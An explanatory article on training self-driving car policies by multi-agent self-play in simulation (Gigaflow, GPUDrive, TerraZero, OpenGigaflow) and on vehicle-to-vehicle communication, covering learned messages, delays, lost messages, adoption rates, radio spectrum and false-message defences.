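Step 3 uses no other car's observation or action. If a neighbour brakes to let car i in, this affects car i's learning only through car i's own next observation and reward.

The drawback of training drivers independently is that their updates are noisy. Suppose a driver is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car whose destination it does not know. Nine times out of ten the oncoming car turns off first, and pulling out earns a return of 1. One time in ten it comes straight on, and the crash earns a return of −20. Pulling out is then worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on average, against 0 for waiting, but the driver can learn this only from samples. If a batch of experience contains ten attempts, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them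 ended in a crash, and the update then makes pulling out more likely. With a hundred attempts, the chance of an update in the wrong direction falls to about 2 per cent, and with a thousand it is negligible.

A central critic given the oncoming car's destination could distinguish the two cases and might need fewer attempts. Independent training uses more attempts instead, and parameter sharing helps supply them because a scene with 100 cars yields 100 records at every step.

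### The Gigaflow world

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built a deliberately plain simulated world. It has eight synthetic road maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, which the program randomly stretches, shears and mirrors. (Mirroring turns a map for right-hand traffic into one for left-hand traffic.) In each copy of the world, the program scatters up to 150 road users over the map and gives each a random destination, often with several points to pass on the way. The simulation uses no scripted scenes or recordings of human driving. Zipper merges, traffic jams and crowded roundabouts arise because many cars with different destinations meet on the same roads.

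Eight GPUs run 38,400 of these worlds in parallel and produce 4.4 billion steps per hour, equivalent to 42 years of driving. A step is one road user's decision and its result. The full training run took just over a trillion steps and covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days. At public cloud prices, the training costs less than five dollars per million kilometres, or no more than about 8,000 dollars for the full run.

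The simulator gets much of its speed by leaving out physical detail. It treats the world as flat, with corrections for places such as overpasses, where two cars can share a map position without touching. It detects collisions but does not compute their effect on the cars.

Once the cars rarely crashed, software bugs caused a large share of the remaining incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained many policies to a high standard, watched videos of their crashes, fixed the faults they found and trained again. Late in development, most of the cars recorded as leaving the road had crossed gaps in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide, so the team allowed a tolerance of 15 centimetres.

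### What each car observes and what the cars share

A Gigaflow car has an observation in four parts:

- its own speed, steering angle, acceleration and position in the lane;
- the 80 nearest points along lane centres, spaced 40 metres apart, with the driving distance from each to the destination, much as a navigation app would supply;
- the 80 nearest points on the edge of the road, about a metre apart, and any nearby stop lines and traffic lights;
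- the 20 nearest road users, without their goals, accelerations or driving styles.

With no memory and no figure for an oncoming car's acceleration, the network cannot tell whether that car is braking.

The network applies the same small set of weights to each neighbour and then combines the results in a way that ignores their order. This avoids a problem with central critics, in which the same input describes a different car every few seconds. It also lets engineers raise the limit of 20 neighbours after training. The trainable system has about six million parameters, which is small for a modern neural network, and a single pass through it chooses actions for every road user in every world.

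The simulator varies how strongly each vehicle responds to throttle and steering, and it gives the policy the exact values for its own vehicle, which a real car may not have. On the road, engineers would have to measure these values, and rain or a heavy load would change them.

The cars share the network's weights, so they learn from one another's experience. The simulator also uses exact positions to compute rewards, for instance to detect collisions between cars. No car can see another's destination or style. By Amato's broad definition, pooling experience is enough to make the training centralised, since a car on the road would not have the other cars' data.

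It is less clear whether Gigaflow's critic receives more information than its driver, because the critic is a separate network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues probed the critic by moving a car around the map, changing its speed, and adding or removing nearby vehicles and obstacles. All of these changes would alter the car's ordinary observation, so the tests show that the critic uses such information but cannot rule out further inputs. In two later systems, described below, the actor and critic are two outputs of one network, so the critic receives exactly the driver's observation.

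### Traffic that misbehaves

Gigaflow randomizes the drivers' reward weights so that the policy doesn't learn to handle only one kind of traffic. Some drivers have heavy weights on lane position and harsh braking, and a rare few will drive against traffic. The policy must therefore allow for the chance that any approaching car is reckless.

One network also controls cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians of different sizes and top speeds. The program multiplies a standard top speed of 20 metres per second by a random factor between two thirds and one and a half, which gives top speeds from about 48 to 108 kilometres an hour. It draws half of these factors below one and half above, so there are as many slow vehicles as fast ones. It also adds random noise to how vehicles move.

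The variety also makes the trained network adjustable. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed only the size and turning circle of a vehicle facing an obstacle, a slender vehicle squeezed past, a compact one made a U-turn and a large one made a three-point turn. Lowering the weight on red lights made the car more likely to run them.

All this variety comes from the settings that the designers chose to randomise and the ranges they chose. Low reward weights produce drivers who notice another car but care little about hitting it, not drivers who fail to notice it.

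### Learning from one record in five

Once the cars can keep to their lanes, most records show a vehicle driving straight between junctions, and the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so the advantage is close to zero. A record's effect on the policy is proportional to its advantage, so these records contribute almost nothing to learning, yet each takes as much computation in the update as any other.

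*Advantage filtering* removes these records. After a round of driving, the program takes the absolute value of each record's estimated advantage and discards the records with the lowest values, up to 80 per cent of the total. Suppose that, of ten records, one has an advantage of +1.5, one has −2.0 and eight lie between −0.01 and +0.01. The first two account for nearly all of the change in the policy, so training on them alone moves it in almost the same direction with about a fifth of the computation.

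The filter keeps both good and bad surprises. A car that squeezes through a gap the critic predicted it couldn't has a large positive advantage, and a car that crashes on an apparently clear road has a large negative one. Throwing away four fifths of the data makes sense only because Gigaflow can generate 42 years of simulated driving per hour. A company collecting data with a fleet of real test cars would hardly do the same.

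### From one minute of training to ten days

To find out when particular skills appeared, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues stopped training at several points and put copies of the policy on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. They ran this scene 100 times at each stage. The table shows their results and the time each stage would take at 4.4 billion steps an hour.

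| Steps of training | Time needed | What happens at the blocked motorway |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 80 seconds | Cars drive out of their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars drive forward, avoid collisions and sometimes change lanes, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 1.1 hours | Cars begin to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars sometimes merge from the left lane, but not reliably |
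| 100 billion | 23 hours | Every car gets through without incident |

In a harder test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without traffic lights. The cars first learned the right turn, then the left turn across traffic and the U-turn. They all succeeded reliably only after a trillion steps.

The cars also got faster. In the first 10 billion steps they covered about 3 million kilometres, or 30 centimetres per 0.3-second step, which is a slow walking pace. Over the whole run they averaged 1.6 metres per step, or about 19 kilometres an hour, roughly what one would expect in city traffic with lights and queues.

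In other tests of the finished policy, the car changed its route when researchers placed an obstruction 156 metres down the road, instead of driving up to it. It also changed lanes when another vehicle cut in, but not when that vehicle drove on normally. The policy has no separate planning program and learned these manoeuvres from a reward that counts events many seconds in the future.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also removed nearby road users one at a time and measured how the outputs of the two networks changed. A speeding car approaching a queue at a red light lowered the critic's estimate because it made a crash more likely, but it hardly changed the driver's action, since the driver was stuck in the queue and could do nothing about it.

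### The benchmarks and 202 collisions

Without any training on their data, the same policy beat the best specialist systems of the time on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. The CARLA result is the least surprising of the three as a test of unfamiliar roads, since Gigaflow's maps are variants of CARLA's own synthetic ones. The nuPlan and Waymax roads come from real cities, and their data contain missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. (On resemblance to human traffic, a separate question, the policy scored 0.62 in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge.)

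The policy was involved in 15 collisions across nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and blamed none on the policy. In nine, the scenario was faulty from the start or sensor noise made another road user appear inside the car. In four, simulated pedestrians walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving away. In the other two, another vehicle ran a red light.

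The Gigaflow car had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The benchmark's own rule-driven cars caused 104 of them, for instance by swerving directly into the Gigaflow car. In another 78, the scenario began with the car already overlapping something, typically a pedestrian. The researchers judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault, but found that problems such as perception errors also contributed to them.

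Their analysis of CARLA is less complete. They attribute 33 per cent of all infractions to gridlock among CARLA's own vehicles, 20 per cent to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road, and 16 per cent to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights, which leaves almost a third unexplained.

These explanations are plausible, but the people who built the driver also decided who was at fault. The automatic rule in nuPlan was stricter. It gave Gigaflow 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it counted some collisions as the car's fault. A cautious human might also have avoided some of the cars that swerved. The 44,097 scenarios last about eight seconds each, which adds up to roughly 100 hours of driving, too little to show how often a rare failure occurs. Gigaflow averages 17.5 years between incidents in much longer tests, but the other cars in those tests are its own safety-minded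 copies.

### One day on one processor

Researchers at New York University studied how much scale the method needs, using real road layouts and far less computing power than Gigaflow.

*pufferdrive 2.0*, a post by the university's EMERGE lab, traces the progress back to Nocturne, a simulator that used maps from the Waymo dataset and ran about 2,000 steps a second. The lab reports that cars trained from scratch with PPO reached their goals 80 per cent of the time after two days on one graphics processor. Its next simulator, GPUDrive, moved the computation onto the graphics processor.

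*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver trained in GPUDrive on 10,000 Waymo scenarios. One small network of about 50,000 parameters controlled up to 64 vehicles per scene. Each car observed the road and other vehicles within 50 metres and had no memory. It could not tell a parked car from one waiting to move. The reward had three terms: +1 for coming within two metres of the goal, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road.

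Training took 24 hours on a single processor and used between one and two billion steps, around a thousandth of Gigaflow's total. In 10,000 scenarios the cars had never driven, 99.81 per cent reached their goals, 0.44 per cent collided with something and 0.31 per cent left the road. The results on the training scenarios were almost identical, at 99.84, 0.38 and 0.26 per cent, so the cars had not simply memorised those scenarios.

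Cornelisse and colleagues compare their results with the best entries in the 2024 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which learned by imitating recordings. Simulated vehicles in those entries collided in 5 to 6 per cent of scenarios and left the road in 6 to 12 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours self-play, because the imitators were trying to reproduce human motion, while the self-play cars only had to reach a goal safely.

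The task was also easier than Gigaflow's. Each scenario lasts nine seconds, and the goal is the point the recorded human driver reached in that time. Cars vanish when they reach their goals, which thins out the traffic, and there are no traffic lights to obey. Even so, a collision rate of 0.44 per cent in drives of at most nine seconds means at least one collision for every 34 minutes of driving. A policy that nearly solves the dataset is therefore still far from driving safely, and Cornelisse and colleagues intend their cars as traffic for testing other systems.

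The group then rebuilt its simulator in C as PufferDrive. In tests by a company that was building a rival, PufferDrive reached 745,000 steps a second on one server-grade processor, compared with 22,000 for GPUDrive.

### Roadworks, wrecks and jaywalkers

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at Applied Intuition, an autonomous-vehicle software company, keep most of Gigaflow's method but criticize its maps and traffic. In their view, Gigaflow's simulated world lacks things any driver will meet, such as crashed vehicles, people crossing mid-block, and construction zones, which random reward weights alone will rarely produce.

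TerraZero takes road layouts from recordings, including about 262,000 nuPlan scenarios from four cities, and discards the recorded traffic. It places the cars being trained at random positions on each map. It also adds a scripted mix of parked buses, pile-ups, construction sites with workers, jaywalkers, and cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model with cautious, ordinary or assertive settings. The mix changes from episode to episode.

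These scripted characters also reduce the risk that copies of one policy develop habits of their own. Gigaflow uses random reward weights and vehicle properties to prevent this. TerraZero uses them too, but it also exposes its policy to drivers that never learned from it, so it combines self-play with training against fixed opponents.

Its cars observe less than Gigaflow's. They receive only one level of map detail, up to 20 road users within 50 metres instead of 200, and the relative position of a single goal, without a chain of waypoints or distances along the route. In 30 per cent of vehicles the program hides even the goal, so the car has to learn to follow the road sensibly without it. The actor and critic share one network of about 3.5 million parameters.

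TerraZero also has its own version of advantage filtering. Instead of discarding records outright, the program draws short stretches of driving at random, and the probability pᵢ of drawing stretch i increases with its total absolute advantage. Surprising moments then make up a larger share of the training data than of the traffic. To correct for this, the program multiplies the influence of each stretch by

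wᵢ = (N·pᵢ)^−β

where N is the number of stretches. If a stretch is four times as likely to be drawn as the average one, N·pᵢ is 4. At β = 1, it counts a quarter as much each time, and the two effects cancel. With β at 0 there is no correction. Wu and colleagues raise β during training, so early updates lean towards surprising moments and later ones lean less.

They tested the finished driver on two benchmarks, val14 and InterPlan, which both give scores from 0 to 100. Val14 draws on 14 common types of nuPlan scenario. InterPlan alters nuPlan scenes to create rare, difficult situations such as roadworks, accident sites, jaywalkers and overtaking against oncoming traffic. The table compares TerraZero with some of the other planners that Wu and colleagues list. PDM-Closed and SPDM are rule-based planners that, at each moment, simulate a set of candidate paths and drive the one with the best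 score. FlowDrive learned by imitating human drivers.

| Driver | How it was made | val14 | InterPlan (80 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's recorded path | Recording | 82.05 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM with 15 candidate paths | Rules | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM with 60 candidate paths | Rules | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – |
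| TerraZero | Self-play with scripted traffic | 94.19 | 70.87 |

The human recording probably scores badly because a replayed path cannot respond when the simulated traffic departs from the original. The two self-play systems differ by 0.39 points on val14, which is too small a gap to mean much. TerraZero did better at avoiding at-fault collisions (99.02 against 98.4), while Gigaflow made slightly more progress along its route.

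The planners' scores differ more on InterPlan. The rule-based systems score much lower in unusual scenes, and improving SPDM in those scenes made it slightly worse at ordinary driving. TerraZero leads both benchmarks with the same network. On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenarios, it loses points mostly on progress, where it scores 67.1, compared with 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions, so it is more likely to get stuck behind an obstruction than to hit one.

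Wu and colleagues credit their invented hazards for the result, and they note that the InterPlan scenes resemble what the policy had practised. Cones, wrecks and jaywalkers are in both, so the result is a weaker test of handling the unforeseen than it first seems. The researchers also chose the policy's reward settings separately for each benchmark, without retraining. A company could do the same for a real car, but only if it knew in advance what kind of driving to expect.

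### Do the maps have to be real?

*TerraZero* also examines whether training on real road layouts helps. Wu and colleagues trained five separate policies, each on a different source of maps, including one with only five synthetic CARLA towns and another with hundreds of thousands of recorded Waymo scenes. They tested each policy on Waymo roads and on the nuPlan cities. The scores depended on the test location and hardly at all on the training maps, both for the safety of a single car among replayed traffic and for resemblance to human driving. Each combination covered only about 100 scenarios, so the experiment could have missed small differences.

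OpenGigaflow, which appeared in late 2026, supports the same conclusion. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes an open-source version of Gigaflow built by the car-parts maker Valeo, the German research group KE:SAI and EMERGE lab. Its cars train only on CARLA maps, yet they match the benchmark performance of both Gigaflow and TerraZero. The team needed one graphics processor for a training recipe that originally took eight.

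Charraut and colleagues combined fast C code with custom programs for graphics processors. Their system runs 10.5 million steps a second on eight of the newest cards, so a trillion steps would take about 26 hours. The code, environments and trained drivers are all public. Researchers previously had no equivalent of Gigaflow that they could run.

| | Steps per second | Maps used in training | Training hardware | Main results |
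|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow (2025) | 1.2 million on 8 processors | 8 synthetic maps, randomly distorted | 8 processors, under 10 days | val14: 93.8 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, using GPUDrive (2025) | 22,000 on 1 processor | 10,000 Waymo scenarios | 1 processor, 24 hours | 99.81% of cars reach goals in unseen Waymo scenes |
| TerraZero (July 2026) | 1.3 million on 1 processor, 2.8 million on 8 | Real nuPlan maps with invented traffic | 16 processors | val14: 94.19; InterPlan: 70.87 |
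| OpenGigaflow (late 2026) | 10.5 million on 8 processors | CARLA maps | 1 processor | Matches Gigaflow and TerraZero |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because processors improved between 2025 and 2026 and a step takes more computation when the car observes more of its surroundings. The sources also disagree about Gigaflow's speed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 4.4 billion steps an hour, or about 1.2 million a second, which is the figure used in the table. Wu and colleagues report 530,000 a second.

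The four systems provide somewhat less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University co-authored three of them: Gigaflow, the GPUDrive study and OpenGigaflow. TerraZero comes from a separate team, but it adds scripted traffic. Still, the systems differ in code, maps and network size, and their similar scores make it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one simulator.

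They also show that a driver can reach the top of these benchmarks when its critic has no more information than the driver. Training with privileged information can produce similar results. *DriveZero* (2026) uses PPO to train a teacher with privileged information in interactive worlds built from driving logs. With a search over possible actions at each moment of the test, the teacher averages 93.57 across three sets of nuPlan scenarios, with and without reactive traffic. A student that uses only cameras then learns from the paths the teacher drives. The teacher's average combines val14 with two other sets, so it can't be ranked directly against Gigaflow or TerraZero, but the scores are close enough that neither approach has a clear lead on the benchmark.

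## Keep sharing information between vehicles while they drive

Training cannot give the waiting car information about whether a vehicle is behind the parked van today. Advocates of connected driving want to send it this information by radio. They argue that if other cars' data improves driving in the simulator, engineers should connect the cars so that the data remains available on the road.

### What a message is worth at the junction

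In the earlier turning example, a clear crossing returns 1, a crash returns −20 and waiting returns 0. Pulling out blind leads to a crash one time in ten, for an average return of −1.1, so a well-trained car always waits. If a message always reports the hidden car, the waiting car can pull out in the nine clear cases and wait in the tenth, which raises the average to 0.9. Better training cannot achieve this without the message, because the car's own sensors cannot tell the two situations apart.

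The message can come from the hidden car, another car with a better view or a roadside camera. *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a roadside unit that warns a car about a hidden pedestrian in time for it to brake. Its benchmark, V2XBench, tests the car in a simulator that reacts to what the car does, because comparing planned paths with recordings would miss this kind of benefit.

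On motorways, too, the car ahead blocks a driver's view of the one in front of it. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) simulated emergency braking at 130 kilometres an hour in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*. Drivers who can detect only the car directly ahead react one after another, and their delays add up along the queue. A radio alert from the first braking car can reach equipped cars further back before the drivers in between react. The researchers assume that an alert cuts a driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 0.75, so at that speed the car travels 63 metres less before braking starts.

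### What cars can send

*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, lists raw sensor data, processed perception results and intentions as the things vehicles exchange. These vary widely in size. Cars in the motorway study broadcast a routine 400-byte message ten times a second. The figures for images, compressed features and waypoints in the table below come from *Ego-Centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Gao and Zhang, 2025). The Stop/Go message comes from *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

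| Content | Size | What the waiting car gains |
|---|---|---|
| Position and speed | 400 bytes per message | The location of an equipped car behind the van |
| Raw camera image | About 11 million bytes, uncompressed | Everything in the sender's view |
| Compressed sensor features | About 8,200 bytes per update | The main contents of that view |
| Intended path | About 14 bits per waypoint | Where the sender is about to go |
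| Stop or Go | The sender's identity, its choice and the time | Whether the sender means to enter the junction |

Compressed features can include information about vehicles that have no radio, provided that the sender can detect them. But the receiver needs a network that can decode the features, which is a problem if two manufacturers train their networks separately. A standard position message avoids this problem. *OmniV2X* (2026) describes a planner that uses standardised messages and needs less than 1.4 kilobytes a second.

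### How a policy learns to send and use messages

Designers can fix the meaning of the messages and leave the policy to learn how to act on them. Fan and colleagues do this for a four-way junction without traffic lights, where half the cars are connected and the other half behave like hesitant, ordinary or aggressive human drivers. Every tenth of a second, each connected car at the head of its lane goes through four steps:

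1. It builds a picture of the nearby vehicles from the latest messages it has received. A roadside unit reports the positions of the human-driven cars.
2. A network estimates each human driver's intentions from up to 30 past records.
3. The shared policy, trained with PPO, chooses Stop or Go, and the car broadcasts the choice.
4. A fixed priority rule compares all the Go requests the car knows of and changes its own to Stop if it conflicts with a more urgent one. The rule also checks for conflicts with human-driven cars.

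With Stop/Go messages, 97.53 per cent of vehicles got through and 0.10 per cent (about four vehicles) collided in 45 test runs of 90 vehicles each. Without the messages, 90.77 per cent got through and 1.22 per cent (about 49 vehicles) collided. The messages clearly helped, but the priority rule also contributed, since it still overrode a fifth to a quarter of the policy's choices late in training. A purely rule-based controller cleared every vehicle but took 97 seconds on average, compared with 35 for the learned policy.

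Training can also settle what the messages mean. Each car j then has an extra network that turns its observation into a short list of numbers, mⱼ = f(oⱼ), and car i's policy receives mⱼ alongside its own observation. The program changes the weights φ of the message network in the direction

average of [ Aᵢ · ∇log π(aᵢ | oᵢ, mⱼ) · ∇f(oⱼ) ]

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of the receiver's action, the first gradient is with respect to the message and the second is with respect to φ. Before training, the numbers in the message have no meaning. Suppose the waiting car happens to brake when the sender can detect a car behind the van, and braking turns out well. The update then shifts the sender's numbers towards values that make the receiver brake in that situation. The simulator runs all the networks on one computer, so it can trace a result back from the receiver's action to the sender's weights.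 On the road, the cars send each other only the messages.

Earlier systems differ mainly in which agents receive what information. According to Wang, Gao and Zhang, CommNet pools the internal states of all agents into one message, while ATOC uses an attention unit to choose which agents communicate.

### A communicative world model

A *world model* is a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, so that a policy can practise on predicted scenes. In June 2025, Wang, Gao and Zhang introduced CALL, in which cars share the compact codes their world models use, along with the waypoints they intend to follow. Each car wants only to maximise its own reward. A car does the following at every step:

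1. It starts from a bird's-eye map of its surroundings, 128 by 128 pixels, and compresses it into a code z. A second list of 2,048 numbers, h, carries the memory of earlier steps. The planned waypoints form a third item, w.
2. It compares its predictions for recent steps with what its network later encoded. If the error exceeds a threshold c, it extends its communication range by five metres.
3. It receives z, h and w from the cars within range. Because all the cars use the same encoder and decoder, it can turn these codes back into maps and add the missing vehicles and their paths to its own.
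4. The world model predicts the next K steps from the combined information.
5. The policy chooses actions to maximise the predicted return, v = r̂₀ + γ·r̂₁ + … + γᴷ·v(x̂_K), where r̂ is a predicted reward and x̂_K is the predicted situation at the end.

If a car between the waiting car and the hidden one can detect both, the code it sends contains the hidden car, so the waiting car can add that car to its map without detecting it. If the hidden car also sends its waypoints, the waiting car can tell whether it will turn off or come straight on.

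The rule in step 2 has a weakness in this case. A hidden car that has not yet affected anything in view causes no prediction error, so it does not trigger the waiting car to extend its range. The message has to come from a car already within range. The published procedure also has no step for reducing the range.

Wang, Gao and Zhang tested CALL in one CARLA town, on routes about 150 metres long with 150 vehicles, and in a larger setting for which the paper gives both 230 and 250 vehicles. The car chose among three accelerations and five steering angles. They compared CALL with a driver that used only its own observation, in the style of the single-car system Think2Drive, and with one that received all available information. They also tested a version that shared the codes but not the waypoints.

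In the 150-vehicle setting, CALL earned about twice the return of the driver without messages. The table shows test results over 15,000 steps. Success is the percentage of waypoints the car reached, and collision is the percentage of steps it spent in collision.

| Information received | Success | Average time to collision | Collision steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 80% | 2.23 | 0.59% |
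| Codes without waypoints | 52% | 1.52 | 0.63% |
| CALL: codes and waypoints from selected cars | 87% | 2.85 | 0.28% |

Sharing intended paths therefore helped a great deal, and CALL did better than the driver that received everything. Wang, Gao and Zhang suspect that the extra information acted as noise, which would fit the poor results of central critics that received the whole scene without structure. Sharing also raised the accuracy of the world model's predictions from 75 to 87 per cent five steps ahead and from 58 to 72 per cent 60 steps ahead.

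On average, CALL used 0.106 megabytes, compared with 5.417 when every car shared with every other car. Thresholds between 10 and 80 all worked well, so the threshold does not need precise tuning. Still, 8,200 bytes per update is about twenty times the size of a routine position message, and many senders share the same channel at a crowded junction.

These results provide little evidence of how the method would work with real sensors or radios. The simulator built the bird's-eye maps from exact vehicle positions, and the comparison included no other communication method. Wang, Gao and Zhang leave uncertainty in the sharing process to later work.

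### Late, lost and inaccurate messages

A delayed position report is less accurate at motorway speed than in town. At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a position that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 3 metres, and one that is 0.5 seconds old is off by 15 metres, about three car lengths.

If the message includes a speed and a time stamp, the receiver can correct most of the position error caused by delay. It moves the reported car forward by speed × t, where t is the delay, and the remaining error is at most ½·a·t² if the car has been braking or accelerating at rate a. For emergency braking at 9 metres per second squared, that is 4.5 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 1.1 metres after 0.5. A late intention is harder to correct, because the receiver cannot extrapolate a switch from Stop to Go from an earlier message.

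*Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025) reports that most systems in a 2025 cooperative driving contest assumed ideal or simplified communication channels. *DCT-MARL* (2025), which trains platoons of connected vehicles, notes that most studies consider either delayed or lost messages, but not both.

Fan and colleagues delayed vehicle positions by 30 to 180 milliseconds in one set of tests and dropped 10 to 50 per cent of position messages in another. Completion and collision rates barely changed, but vehicles took longer to cross, by one to two standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. Delaying or dropping the Stop/Go messages had even less effect. However, the task is forgiving, because a car approaching at 50 kilometres an hour can revise its choice about 40 times before the stop line, and a position 180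 milliseconds old is only 2.5 metres out. Abrupt behaviour by human drivers had a much larger effect on collisions. In heavy traffic, 8.42 per cent of vehicles collided when aggressive simulated drivers braked, accelerated or changed lanes without warning, compared with 0.10 per cent without this behaviour.

*Defer to Plan* (2026) tested a planner with roadside data up to 600 milliseconds late. Its average path error rose by 2.34 per cent, from about 60 centimetres to 61. Errors in the reported positions did more harm, raising the path error by 4 per cent at the highest noise level. The planner learned to rely more on its own sensors when the roadside data was out of sync with them. That is sensible, but the small increase in error may also mean that the planner was not getting much from the roadside data in the first place.

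Real links can be slower than many simulations assume. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) cites a delay of eight frames reported by the CooperScene benchmark, which measured communication among three connected vehicles and a roadside unit over a cellular V2X link. At the ten frames a second common in laser-ranging data, that would be 0.8 seconds, or 24 metres of travel at motorway speed. *Fresh, Not Full* has the cars send less so that messages arrive sooner, with a full message every tenth frame and only small updates in between. Confirming a prediction takes about one byte, compared with twelve for sending the feature itself.

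### Driving when the messages stop

A policy that always receives messages in training has no reason to learn what to do without them. Designers can prevent this by deleting messages at random:

1. Next to each message, the policy's input has a flag for whether anything arrived and a number for its age.
2. The program draws a loss rate p for each episode, anywhere from 0 to 1.
3. At every step it deletes each message with probability p and leaves the last received version in place, or zeros if there is none.
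4. Training continues as usual, so the policy learns how far to trust a message of a given age and, when p is near 1, how to drive without any.

Without the flag, a missing message would look the same as an absent car. At ten messages a second and 50 per cent loss, any five consecutive messages are all lost only about 3 per cent of the time if each loss is independent. On a real road, losses may cluster, because a truck that blocks the view can also weaken the signal.

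Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the same principle to delay. They trained cars with message delays that varied between zero and five steps, and added a *safety shield*, a program that alters commands that would bring vehicles too close together. In 50 simulated test episodes with a fixed two-step delay, cars trained for delay and using the shield had 2 collisions. Cars with a shield but no training for delay had 15, and cars trained for delay without the shield had 42, so the shield mattered more than the training in this test. Cars trained with varying delays had no collisions. The returns are less trustworthy, because they rose from 120 to 162 as the fixed delay grew from one step to five, and longer delays should not make driving easier.

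Smith and colleagues also tested the policies on one-tenth-scale cars on a miniature motorway with up to two obstacles. Cars that exchanged messages had no collisions. Cars without communication had one collision in each layout with obstacles and took 7 to 9 per cent longer, which suggests how much worse a car could perform when its link fails. The physical test covered mild conditions, with measured delays of 10 to 20 milliseconds, whereas the researchers expect 50 to 200 milliseconds in production networks.

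Another option is to train a second policy on only the car's own sensors and switch to it when messages become too old. A car passing the van at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 11 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so switching 8 metres from a hidden pedestrian is too late. The safest rule is never to drive faster than the car's own sensors justify, but that gives up part of the benefit of being connected.

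### Few cars can send anything

The main objection to relying on messages is that most cars on the road have no suitable radio. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues say that more than 30 per cent of the world's vehicles already have driver assistance sensors, while V2X deployment is only beginning. A warning between two cars works only if both have the equipment. If a share p of cars has it, the chance that both cars in a random pair do is p², or 1 per cent when one car in ten is connected.

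Let q be the probability that a hidden car would have reported itself. For the car behind the van, the expected value of pulling out whenever no warning arrives is 0.9 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 20, which is positive only when q exceeds 0.55. If the crash penalty is 1,000 instead of 20, q has to exceed 0.99. Even when q is low, a warning can prevent a crash if the car would otherwise have pulled out. But a car that would otherwise always wait gains nothing unless q is above the threshold.

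Results from recorded traffic are similar. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) scored the danger from road users who cannot see each other. While one is hidden from the other, the score adds up a weight that grows with their relative speed and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. Connected cars share everything they detect, including unconnected vehicles. The table gives the average risk between vehicles in the worst tenth of cases at two Chinese junctions, as a percentage of the risk with no connected cars.

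| Share of cars connected | Chance that both of two cars are connected | Remaining risk, Tianjin | Remaining risk, Changchun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 85% | 92% |
| 50% | 25% | 65% | 82% |
| 75% | 56% | 37% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% | 22% | 42% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Changchun has denser traffic and needs more connected cars for the same gain. On a merging lane in the Waymo data, a quarter of the risk remained even with every car connected, because some hidden vehicles were not visible to any car. The calculation also assumes that messages arrive instantly.

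A fleet can benefit from sharing information well before every car is connected. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried letting unconnected cars receive warnings without sending any. With 25 per cent of cars connected, this reduced risk more than ordinary two-way sharing did with 75 per cent connected, and the benefit levelled off at about 50 per cent. The unconnected cars still need a receiver, but that should cost less than a full set of sensors and a transmitter.

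Messages and on-board sensors also complement each other. In the motorway study, halving collisions required 45 per cent of vehicles to have both, compared with about 55 per cent with V2X alone and 66 per cent with sensors alone. A roadside camera also helps because it can report vehicles that have no radio. With the roadside unit at Fan and colleagues' junction, all vehicles got through whether 25 or 75 per cent of them were connected. The higher share shortened the average crossing from 23.7 to 18.2 seconds but did not reduce collisions, which were already near zero. Some benefits, such as the smoother traffic flow that researchers sought in a 100-car road test, may not need V2X.

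Radio rules also limit which vehicles can exchange messages. China reserved 5,905 to 5,925 megahertz for direct cellular V2X in 2018. The US Federal Communications Commission moved its road-safety band to 5,895 to 5,925 megahertz in 2020 and adopted final rules for cellular V2X there in 2024. The European Commission's 2020 decision covers 5,875 to 5,935 megahertz and does not prescribe one technology. Cellular V2X and the older Wi-Fi-based systems cannot exchange messages directly, so two connected cars in Europe may be unable to warn each other.

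### False messages

An attacker could report a car that doesn't exist to make others brake, or report a clear road when a car is coming. Digital signatures can establish who sent a message but not whether it is true. Hu and colleagues treat robustness against malicious senders as a separate research area and list the defences ROBOSAC and CP-Guard among its milestones. With ROBOSAC, a car compares its results with and without the data from a sample of partners and rejects partners whose data changes the results too much.

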